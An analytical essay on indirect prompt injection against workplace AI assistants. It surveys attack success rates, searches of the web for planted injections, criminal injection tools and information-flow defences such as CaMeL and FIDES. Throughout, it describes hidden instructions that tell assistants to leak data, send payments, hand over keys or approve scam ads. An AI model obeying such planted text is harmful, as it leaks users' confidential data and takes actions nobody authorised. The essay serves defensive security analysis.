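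The studies contradict vendors who claim, based on a fixed test, that a filter or a marked-up prompt stops nearly all attacks. They are consistent with the more modest claim that good training and several safeguards make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. But the competition's evidence for that claim covers models rather than complete products, and the evidence for complete products comes mostly from their developers.

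### A test that could decide between the two views

In a fairer test, attackers would target a complete workplace assistant with all its safeguards on and a mailbox full of invented secrets. An outside organisation would choose the attackers and tell them how the defences work. The attackers would see what a paying customer can see, such as the assistant's answers, but not a filter's internal scores. An attempt would succeed if any secret reached the attacker, whether or not the assistant concealed the leak. The organisers would also measure how much ordinary work the assistant still completed, because otherwise it could pass easily by ignoring all outside mail.

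The most informative result would be a curve showing the share of scenarios broken after one, ten, a thousand or more attempts. The vendor would then repair what the attackers had found, and the attackers would start again. If David C is right, the curve should keep rising, and each repair should lower it only until the attackers adjust. If the developers are right, it should level off at a low share, and each round should take the attackers more effort than the last.

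Running the test with individual safeguards switched off would show which ones help prevent leaks. A product might leak nothing because its model resisted the attack, or simply because a rule blocked unknown addresses, so the organisers would also have to record what the model tried to do.

Researchers at Aim and later Varonis have already run informal versions of part of this test by adapting their attacks to Copilot, a full commercial product. Both succeeded, but they relied on mistakes in the surrounding software as well as on the model following the attackers' instructions. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

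A public contest described by Reflection AI comes closer. Gray Swan is offering large prizes over three weeks for indirect prompt injections against agent products as customers use them. Reflection AI calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. AI developers, including Reflection AI, are paying for the contest, so its results would be more persuasive if the organisers published them in full for every vendor, including the number of attempts.

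Even a contest in which no attacker succeeded would not refute the strict form of the first view. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence can never prove it robust. The vendor could say only that, as of the contest date, those attackers had not got the data out of that version of the product in the time they had.

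## How low must the success rate be, and are real attackers doing this?

Even a perfect contest would only measure how often attacks succeed. Ines's company would still have to decide whether that rate was low enough, which depends on how often attackers try and how much harm a leak would do.

### How small chances add up

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

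The table applies this to three success rates from the Gray Swan competition: 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 2% for the same model if unconcealed harm also counts, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first row is for an imaginary model fifty times as robust as Opus 4.5.

| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed to pass one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
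| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 6,932 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 139 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% | 35 |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 8 |

A company can also calculate the highest success rate per attempt, p, that keeps its risk acceptable. If it expects n attempts and will accept a probability q of any leak, p can be at most 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n), which is close to q/n when q is small. For example, if it expects 10,000 malicious emails to reach its assistants and wants the chance of any leak to stay below 1%, p can be at most about one in a million. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million attempts without a success, eleven times as many as participants made on all 13 models in the competition.

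### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Anthropic's benchmark results for Opus 4.5 suggest that this assumption can make the predictions far too high. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, so the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

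The most likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. Imagine 100 scenarios with an average success rate of 5%. If the rate is 5% in each scenario, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in nearly all of them. But the average is also 5% if attacks always succeed in five scenarios and never in the other 95, and then repeated attempts don't help. Real scenarios lie somewhere between these extremes, and this variation makes the formula overestimate how many an attacker will break.

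Repeating the same wording has a similar effect. Models choose their words partly at random, so an email that fails once may work later, but a model that has learned to recognise a trick will probably resist it every time. Detection and patching also help the defender. If a filter raises an alert after the third email, the company can block the sender. A vendor that discovers the attack can block the route the data leaves by before the attacker makes the other 136 attempts.

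An attacker can learn from his failures, so his fiftieth version should be better than his first. If he practises on his own subscription, Ines's company receives only one email, and that email's chance of success may be far higher than 0.5%. The number of malicious emails that arrive is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker.

### One email to thousands of employees

An attacker can instead send one email to everybody. With 5,000 employees and a success rate of 0.5%, the expected number of leaks is 25. If the outcomes were independent, the actual number would almost always be between 10 and 40.

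But all 5,000 assistants run the same model and receive the same text. In the extreme case, the wording works on all of them or none, so there is a 99.5% chance of no leaks and a 0.5% chance of 5,000. The average is still 25, but a security team that had prepared for about 25 leaks from each mailing would be badly unprepared for 5,000. Real mailings should fall between these extremes, because employees ask their assistants different questions.

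The attacker's gain differs too. Repeated attempts on Ines can expose only what she is allowed to read, and after one success the supplier already has the prices. In a mass mailing, each success can expose another employee's mailbox. A mass mailing is also easier to notice, because one suspicious recipient can warn the others. But if all 5,000 employees have access to the same confidential file, the mailing gives the attacker 5,000 chances to obtain it.

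### Worst case or expected loss

Security engineers usually judge a control by the worst case, in which a capable attacker knows how it works and keeps trying. They accept a tiny chance of failure. Someone could guess a random 128-bit encryption key, but the chance is about one in 10^38 per guess, and a wrong guess doesn't help with the next. A guardrail that stops 99.5% of attempts fails this standard because attackers can make enough attempts to get through and can learn from each one.

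Teams that deal with fraud and phishing manage their expected loss, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the average loss per success. They buy protection as long as it saves more than it costs. OpenAI's example of a cap on refunds follows this approach, and so does Google's policy of improving its defences continuously without expecting to finish.

Some invented figures illustrate where each standard works. A customer service assistant faces 2,000 attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and its software caps refunds at €50. The company should expect ten false refunds a year, costing at most €500, and would be foolish to spend €100,000 preventing them. Leaking the hinge prices, however, would cost it €200,000 in worse terms from suppliers. A supplier who makes 100 independent attempts at the same success rate has a 39% chance of getting them, so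 the expected loss from one persistent supplier is about €79,000.

The second calculation is also much less reliable. A company that handles thousands of refunds soon learns how many are fraudulent, whereas Ines's company has no idea how many suppliers are trying to get its prices. Expected loss is a sensible standard when losses are small, capped and frequent enough to measure. The worst case is the better standard when a single leak would do lasting damage, or when an attacker can pick out the most valuable target and practise in private. Most companies have both kinds of data, so they could let an assistant with ordinary guardrails search delivery notes but protect the details of an unannounced takeover with a hard rule.

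Outsiders may also demand more than an estimate. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, argues that an auditor checking compliance with rules on health or payment data won't accept an instruction to the model as proof of access control, and will want a record showing that software enforced the limits on access. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, but the argument is reasonable where the law requires a company to show who could open which data.

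His remedy is to check every data request an assistant makes against the company's access policy. That would limit what an attacker can reach, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped EchoLeak, because in his design the agent still inherits its user's permissions.

To manage an expected loss, a company must also be able to limit each loss, and many apparently cannot. Freestone cites a Kiteworks survey of 225 organisations in which 55% to 63% could not restrict agents to a particular purpose, shut them down or isolate them from the network.

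### What searches of the open web found

Applying either standard requires some idea of how often real attackers try. In April 2026, Google reported a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. Software first looked for phrases familiar from attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and mostly found articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by purpose, and people checked the results.

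Most of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business, guide AI systems or keep them away. One sent AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data, but these were crude, and the example Google shows appears to be a site owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't publish the counts, so that could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't report whether any injection worked on a real system.

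Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

Only 13 of these were meant to take data. Nine targeted the model's own instructions and four targeted other secrets. By comparison, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them print random numbers, and 4,093 were meant to protect the site's content or personal information from automated use.

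Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such texts work. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

The success rates against a workplace assistant could be higher or lower than these. The models had no tools and only had to summarise a page, and nobody revised the injections that failed. Some models also produced no usable answer when a page was too long, which lowered the measured success rate without making the models safer. But the injections stay online for a long time. Of the pages for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection, so even a weak one may have many chances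 to work.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* is more alarming. His employer, the security firm Forcepoint, searched live websites for four common phrases, and he describes ten of the injections it found. One instructs an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete files, and a third to hand over an API key. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he documents no payment, deletion or theft. The API key injection also contains the word "flag", the usual term for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been a puzzle.

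Sewani takes the reuse of templates on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but no evidence of coordination. Site owners may have copied a popular text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Freestone nevertheless writes that the two companies had reported data theft through attacks on AI systems in production, though neither company's report identifies a victim.

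The clearest criminal case involves advertising. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page selling "military glasses" that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found in December 2025. Hidden text on the page instructed any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. The scammer clearly hoped to profit, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a trick fooled an ad checker in actual use. It ranks attacks by what the attacker wanted because defenders have little information about which ones succeed.

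All these searches could have missed many attacks on workplace assistants. They covered public web pages, whereas the attacks on Copilot, Gemini and Agentforce used emails, shared documents, invitations and web forms, which no public archive contains. The searches also relied heavily on stock phrases. Aim's EchoLeak email read like office correspondence, so a search for those phrases would probably have missed it even on a public page.

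### Tools for sale and unconfirmed thefts

*Notes from Underground* (July 2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes tools for sale on criminal forums that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. One tool produces a calendar invitation that tells the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Some calendars add an invitation automatically, so the recipient wouldn't have to accept it.

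This is evidence that criminals are interested and know the methods researchers have published, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint calls them experimental, doubts that an assistant would obey the text in one of the PDFs, and hasn't seen attackers use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale.

None of these reports gives evidence readers can check that anyone has stolen company data through an assistant. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes one such theft as confirmed, saying that a British law firm lost privileged documents through its AI document assistant, but it doesn't name the firm. It says the firm notified the UK's data-protection regulator, whose records could eventually show whether the theft happened.

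Two newer entries in the OECD's incident monitor also describe flaws that researchers found. Despite its title, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws that the firm Capsule Security discovered in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) covers one that Varonis discovered. The vendors patched all of these flaws.

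### Why the silence proves little

The more likely a theft is to become public, the more strongly the lack of confirmed thefts suggests that few have happened. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 12% chance that 20 thefts had all stayed secret. For 100 thefts, that chance would be 0.003%. But if each theft had only a one in a hundred chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 had stayed secret.

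The share is probably low, because the employee may see only an ordinary answer. Freestone points out that there may be no malware, phishing link or unusual login to trigger an alarm. In EchoLeak, only Microsoft could readily have seen where the data went.

Fixes also leave few traces. When a company has to install a patch, its security team learns about the flaw and can search old logs for signs of an attack. Microsoft, Google and Atlassian repaired their assistants on their own servers, so customers had no patch to install. A vendor can also pay a researcher a bounty and fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so customers may never learn that they were exposed.

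A gang that demands a ransom or sells stolen files has to show that it has them. The lack of reported attacks is therefore better evidence against large-scale extortion than against quiet spying, since a spy like the hinge supplier would never reveal that he had his rivals' prices.

### Whether attackers have cheaper methods

A simpler explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that criminals don't need prompt injection. Proofpoint suspects that most attackers have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. An attacker who obtains an employee's password can search her mailbox directly, without having to guess what she will ask her assistant.

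Two reported breaches fit this explanation, although both accounts are second-hand. Shadow AI Watch describes how an attacker reached the internal systems of Vercel, a web-hosting company, through an AI tool called Context.ai. A Vercel employee had given the tool access to a work account. The attacker got into Context.ai and used that access to take over the account, without having to trick a model. According to an analysis the site cites, the breach began when a Context.ai employee downloaded game cheats infected with password-stealing malware.

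The other case is a large theft of data from Mexican institutions. Xcitium's *Claude Code Mexico Breach* (2026) reports allegations that the attackers used Claude Code to speed up an otherwise familiar kind of break-in. If the allegations are true, the attackers used their own AI tool rather than making an organisation's assistant leak its data.

This explanation accounts for the evidence at least as well as a hidden wave of thefts does. It also fits the web searches, which found plenty of people experimenting and very few trying to steal anything. But organisations can't count on it to protect them for long, because what criminals find convenient can change. Google expects attacks to increase as assistants become more valuable targets and criminals use AI agents to cut costs. The tools Proofpoint found are cheap at $150 a month, if they work. David C's forecast of a wave of breaches could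 still come true, although nothing published so far shows that one has begun.

### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence is in the vendors' logs. After fixing a flaw, a vendor could search its records for earlier requests that match the attack and publish how many customers were affected, how far back the search went and what it could have missed. With those details, a statement that nobody exploited the flaw would be strong evidence.

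Vendors could also publish regular figures for each product. These would need to include how many injections reached the assistant, how often the model followed them, how often data left the organisation, and the total number of requests, so that readers could calculate rates. Vendors can count only the injections they recognise, so outside auditors would need to examine a random sample of the remaining requests. Regulators could ask companies that report a breach whether an AI assistant moved the data.

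A company can gather some evidence itself by planting a false password in a file that its assistant can read and no employee has reason to open. If someone tries to use the password, the file has leaked. The company would still need the assistant's logs to find out how it leaked.

If criminals prefer easier methods, the figures should show few serious attempts on workplace assistants. Many attempts and almost no leaks would suggest that the guardrails are working. If the searches of old logs turned up thefts that no customer had noticed, the lack of reported thefts would have been misleading.

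## Can data flows be controlled without making the assistant useless?

The simplest rules outside the model protect Ines's price list by stopping the assistant from using it together with the suppliers' mail, which also prevents the comparison she wants. Information-flow control is more precise because it lets the assistant use both, then blocks any action that would send the result to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Hard rules could protect general products such as Copilot if assistants can still do most office work under such checks. Otherwise, they will mainly suit assistants with narrow jobs.

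### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels each piece of data the assistant reads, passes the labels on to whatever the assistant makes from that data, and checks them before each action. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it.

When the assistant combines data, the result's label keeps the restrictions of every source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to lists of readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. A text based on trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

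In the hinge example, Ines and the supplier may read his email, and Ines and her manager may read the price list, so only Ines may read a comparison of the two. The app can show it to her, but the software would not include it in a request to the supplier's server, whatever instructions the supplier had hidden in his email.

Costa and colleagues propose two checks. The first allows the assistant to take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the action. The second allows it to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read the data. The second check alone doesn't stop an outsider from steering the assistant, but it limits what the outsider can gain by doing so.

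The second check also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without asking Alex first.

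This example also shows the main difficulty. A model's answer can depend on anything in its context, so the software has to assume it depends on everything there. After the assistant reads one email from outside, every later action counts as influenced by an outsider. Designers therefore try to keep untrusted data out of the context of the model that chooses the actions.

### One request through CaMeL

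CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, controls data flows by adding labels to Willison's dual LLM pattern. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the privileged model writes a program for the whole task from the user's request alone, and the program calls the quarantined model whenever it needs information from untrusted text. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

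Suppose Bob, who works for a haulage firm, has left a note in a folder he shares with Ines. She asks her assistant to send the delivery report to the address in Bob's note. The privileged model sees only that request and writes something like this:

```
note = read_file("Bob's note")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", note, EmailAddress)
report = read_file("Delivery report")
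send_email(address, report)
```

The interpreter opens the note and labels it untrusted, because outsiders can edit the folder. It then gives the note to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The address inherits the note's label. The interpreter then opens the report, whose permitted readers are Ines, her manager and Bob. The privileged model sees none of these values. Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies the company's email policy, which in this example requires the recipient to be one of the report's permitted readers.

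Suppose an attacker has edited the note. If he adds an order to email him the hinge prices, the order has no effect, because the program has no line that opens the price list and the quarantined model can't call tools. If he instead replaces Bob's address with his own, the quarantined model returns the false address, which has the right form, and the program tries to send him the report. Nikolaou and colleagues note that separating the two models may not prevent this kind of manipulation. Here the policy blocks the email because the attacker isn't a permitted reader.

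The same policy would stop a genuine request if Bob had written down a new address that wasn't in the company's records. The software can't tell whether Bob or an attacker wrote it, so it must refuse or ask Ines. An example rule in *CaMeLoT* is stricter and forbids direct messages to any untrusted recipient. Under a similar rule for email, the assistant could never carry out Ines's request by itself, because she told it to take the recipient from the note.

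### What the guarantee covers

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that the planning model alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Separating the two models guarantees this. Data-flow security, which depends on the labels and policies, means that untrusted data can't manipulate the details of those calls or the choice between branches of the program. As with the simpler rules, neither property makes the assistant's answers true.

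The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for confidential data covers only direct flows. Someone who can see which tools the assistant calls, or in what order, might still infer something about a secret. The proof also leaves out timing and message length, which can reveal information too. Costa and colleagues think a guarantee against indirect flows would be too restrictive, because an assistant that had read a secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders might observe.

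The tracking software can also contain mistakes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports several in CaMeL. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, changes it to false if a customer's bank balance is low, and sends an email if `rich` is still true. For a wealthy customer, the step that changes `rich` to false never runs. CaMeL updates a variable's label only in steps that run, so `rich` still counts as public and the email reveals that the balance is high.

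CaMeL can also leak data through the loop that restarts it after a failed attempt. Whether a policy blocked the attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and CaMeL doesn't track that bit from one attempt to the next. Enough attempts could reveal the whole secret, and a four-digit code needs only 14 bits. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

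An attacker can't exploit the first gap at will, because the privileged model writes the program before any model reads the attacker's text. He would need a request that happened to produce a suitable program. The string mistake seems more worrying, since programs routinely insert values into strings. Developers can correct such mistakes, and Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that labels track every flow. But the proof doesn't cover whether a company has labelled its data correctly or written sensible policies.

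The checks must also cover every way data can leave. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default and check only tool calls, although their design allows earlier checks. With that default, the software would have missed EchoLeak, in which the data left when the browser displayed an answer. Microsoft's later article recommends treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, but approved sites could still pass data on.

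### How many tasks the checks prevent

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times. The table shows the share of attack-free runs in which CaMeL completed the task.

| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

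The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks. Both models reached the same figure, which suggests that the policies limited CaMeL more than the models' ability did.

Attacks succeeded in none of the 588 attacked runs that finished with the policies on, and in only five of the 622 with them off. The policies therefore stopped few additional attacks, while reducing the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include, so separating the models was generally enough to stop it. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47 combinations, or falsify a detail such as Bob's address.

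CaMeL's developers recorded two attacks as successful in their own evaluation, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, a document specified what the assistant should pay, which the developers do not count among the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

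AgentDojo's original attacks are now too weak to test newer models well. When *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on a selection of them, none succeeded, even without a defence. The paper therefore also reports results on newly generated cases, where attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a guardrail that shares its name with the security firm, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. Its balance between security and usefulness looks much better, although guardrails with similar results have failed against adaptive attackers.

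FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is less rigid than CaMeL because its planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores the data under a name, such as `read_emails_0`, and shows the planning model only the name. The model can pass the name to another tool, query a quarantined model about the contents, or open the contents itself, in which case the stricter label applies.

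The next table shows GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, without attacks. The ordinary assistant reads everything directly. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the assistant finds.

| Tasks | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
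| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary assistant under the same checks. Without checks, the ordinary assistant completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four groups, while FIDES completed 50% with them. However, 152 injections succeeded against the unchecked assistant and none against FIDES with checks, after the researchers discounted three cases that they thought AgentDojo had misjudged.

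Better models should be able to complete some of the lost tasks. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of stored data or made unnecessary calls that made the labels more restrictive. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. But many of the banking failures were by design, because the tasks required the assistant to read an untrusted file and follow its instructions.

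*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lost fewer tasks by showing the planning model more of the data. The software replaces an invoice, for example, with a reference number and a short summary, which can include up to 512 characters of each text field. The planning model can propose sending the invoice to someone, but only a separate program can send it, after checking that a policy has approved that exact request. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.64% of the time, compared with 31.48% without protection. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. However, the summaries release some confidential data to the model and may also carry an attacker's words to it, so the system relies more on its policies to block unsafe requests.

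These systems also need more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected assistant for the median AgentDojo task.

### When the next step depends on the text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed series of tool calls and one final response would be right whatever the data contain. "Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to Ana" qualifies, because the program can handle the summary without the planning model seeing it. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" is data-dependent, because the assistant can't choose its tools until it has read the list. About a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent.

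FIDES can handle some of them by limiting what reaches the planning model. If Ines asks her assistant to schedule any meeting requested in her latest emails, the quarantined model first checks for a request and returns only a yes or no to the planning model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. An attacker could still cause a false meeting, but he couldn't send the planning model an order to open the price list, because it receives only the yes or no.

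The label can include the type of answer, so a company could let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action but block longer untrusted text from doing so. Costa and colleagues didn't use this exception in their evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't tell whether such an exception released something harmless or leaked a secret.

In one proposal, the planning model declares any exceptions to the data-flow rules before it reads anything from outside. For a request to pay a friend whose bank details are on his website, the model's program would include a rule allowing those details to be used for this payment. The model first practises on invented data, so that it can correct mistakes in its program without reading anything an attacker wrote.

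This assistant, called Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the assistant to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the exceptions blocked this attack but reduced the share of tasks completed from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. Garby and colleagues tested only the banking tasks, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on office mail.

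Some requests defeat the separation completely. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. With the policies off, an attacker who could edit the file had the same power they would have over an unprotected assistant.

### Screens, teams of agents and later requests

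An assistant that operates a computer through its screen normally checks the screen after every click to choose its next action. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for such assistants by having the planning model write a program in advance with all the likely branches. A separate model checks the screen for conditions such as a visible cookie banner, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

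The researchers report that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected version solved 57% within five attempts but only 28% on the first. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because the planning model had to reread the full history at every step.

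Policies are also hard to write for clicks. A policy can distinguish sending an email from opening a file, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out. They then put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the assistant clicked on the fake one and opened a malicious site. The attacker had misled the model that looked at the screen, without adding a step to the program. Extra checks, including a second model that examined the same screen, didn't reliably prevent such attacks.

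*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for several cooperating agents that also restricts what they can pass to one another. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. The researchers had to add these descriptions for every tool in both their benchmarks. They regard this as a modest, one-time effort, but it would be a bigger job for an assistant with as many connections as Rovo.

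An assistant that remembers things needs protection that lasts beyond a single request. *SPA* (2026) presents a design that stores the labels with the results of each request. If an attacker plants an instruction on Monday, it still counts as untrusted on Friday, and the planning model still doesn't read it. This addresses the kind of delayed attack that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on an assistant with a memory. The design would not protect Ines if she copied a summary into another product that ignored the labels.

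Nikolaou and colleagues want to find forbidden steps before a program starts. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so it may do a lot of work before it finds that the last step lacks a required approval. CaMeLoT, their extension, examines all the paths the program could take and tells the planning model which one breaks a rule, so that the model can rewrite it. One of their rules reads:

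AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

The program may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data, and this must hold at every step of every path. CaMeLoT can't determine how many times a loop will repeat, so it accounts for every possibility and sometimes rejects a safe program.

### First products

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. In the announcement's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The agent may obey and open the file, but its context then contains private data, so the software blocks it from posting a public comment.

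The announcement lists several limits. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the software treats everything from it as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Once an agent has read an untrusted item directly, the rest of its run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. Developers can have the software ask a person to approve a blocked action. This lets the agent complete some tasks it would otherwise fail, but it brings back the problem of people approving actions without reading them.

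Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, but these don't yet cover all tools. To connect another service through Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone has to describe each tool's output, write code that passes on its labels, and write or choose a policy for it. Neither announcement adds these controls to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

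### How much office work is at stake

Critics can argue that companies buy assistants in large part for data-dependent tasks. AgentDojo gives mixed evidence. Only 5% of its workspace tasks, which involve mail, calendars and files, are data-dependent, compared with more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. But researchers wrote these tasks for a benchmark, and employees may make broader requests. Microsoft's own example, in which Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered emails, is data-dependent from the start. Broad requests like this would also save Alex the most time.

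Preventing data leaks alone should limit an assistant less than the completion rates suggest, because it requires the check on who may read the data but not the check that keeps untrusted text from influencing actions. An assistant could read a supplier's question and decide which file to open, as long as its reply contained only information the supplier was allowed to see. In the travel tasks, many tools could run after the assistant had read untrusted text, provided no confidential data leaked, and the checks did not lower the ordinary assistant's completion rate. But those tasks were an easy case because they never required the assistant to release a secret.

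Ines's suppliers would be a harder case. They have no accounts at her company, so no internal file lists them as permitted readers, and the software would block even a reply that gave a delivery date. Someone would have to mark the delivery schedule as suitable for suppliers, or Ines would have to approve each reply. But the assistant could now compare the suppliers' offers with the confidential price list and show her the result, because nothing in that task has to leave the company.

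Independent auditors could settle the question by taking a random sample of real requests from several companies and running the same assistant on copies of the data, with and without the checks. They would count the tasks it finished alone, finished after an approval, and couldn't finish, and record why each failure happened. Attackers who knew the policies would try to extract planted secrets from both versions. If most failures came from the planning model's mistakes and missing labels, better models and more careful labelling could fix them. If most of the failed tasks required the assistant to act freely on text from outsiders, companies would have to give up those tasks or accept the risk. Microsoft could start by publishing how often the checks in GitHub Copilot CLI interrupt ordinary work.
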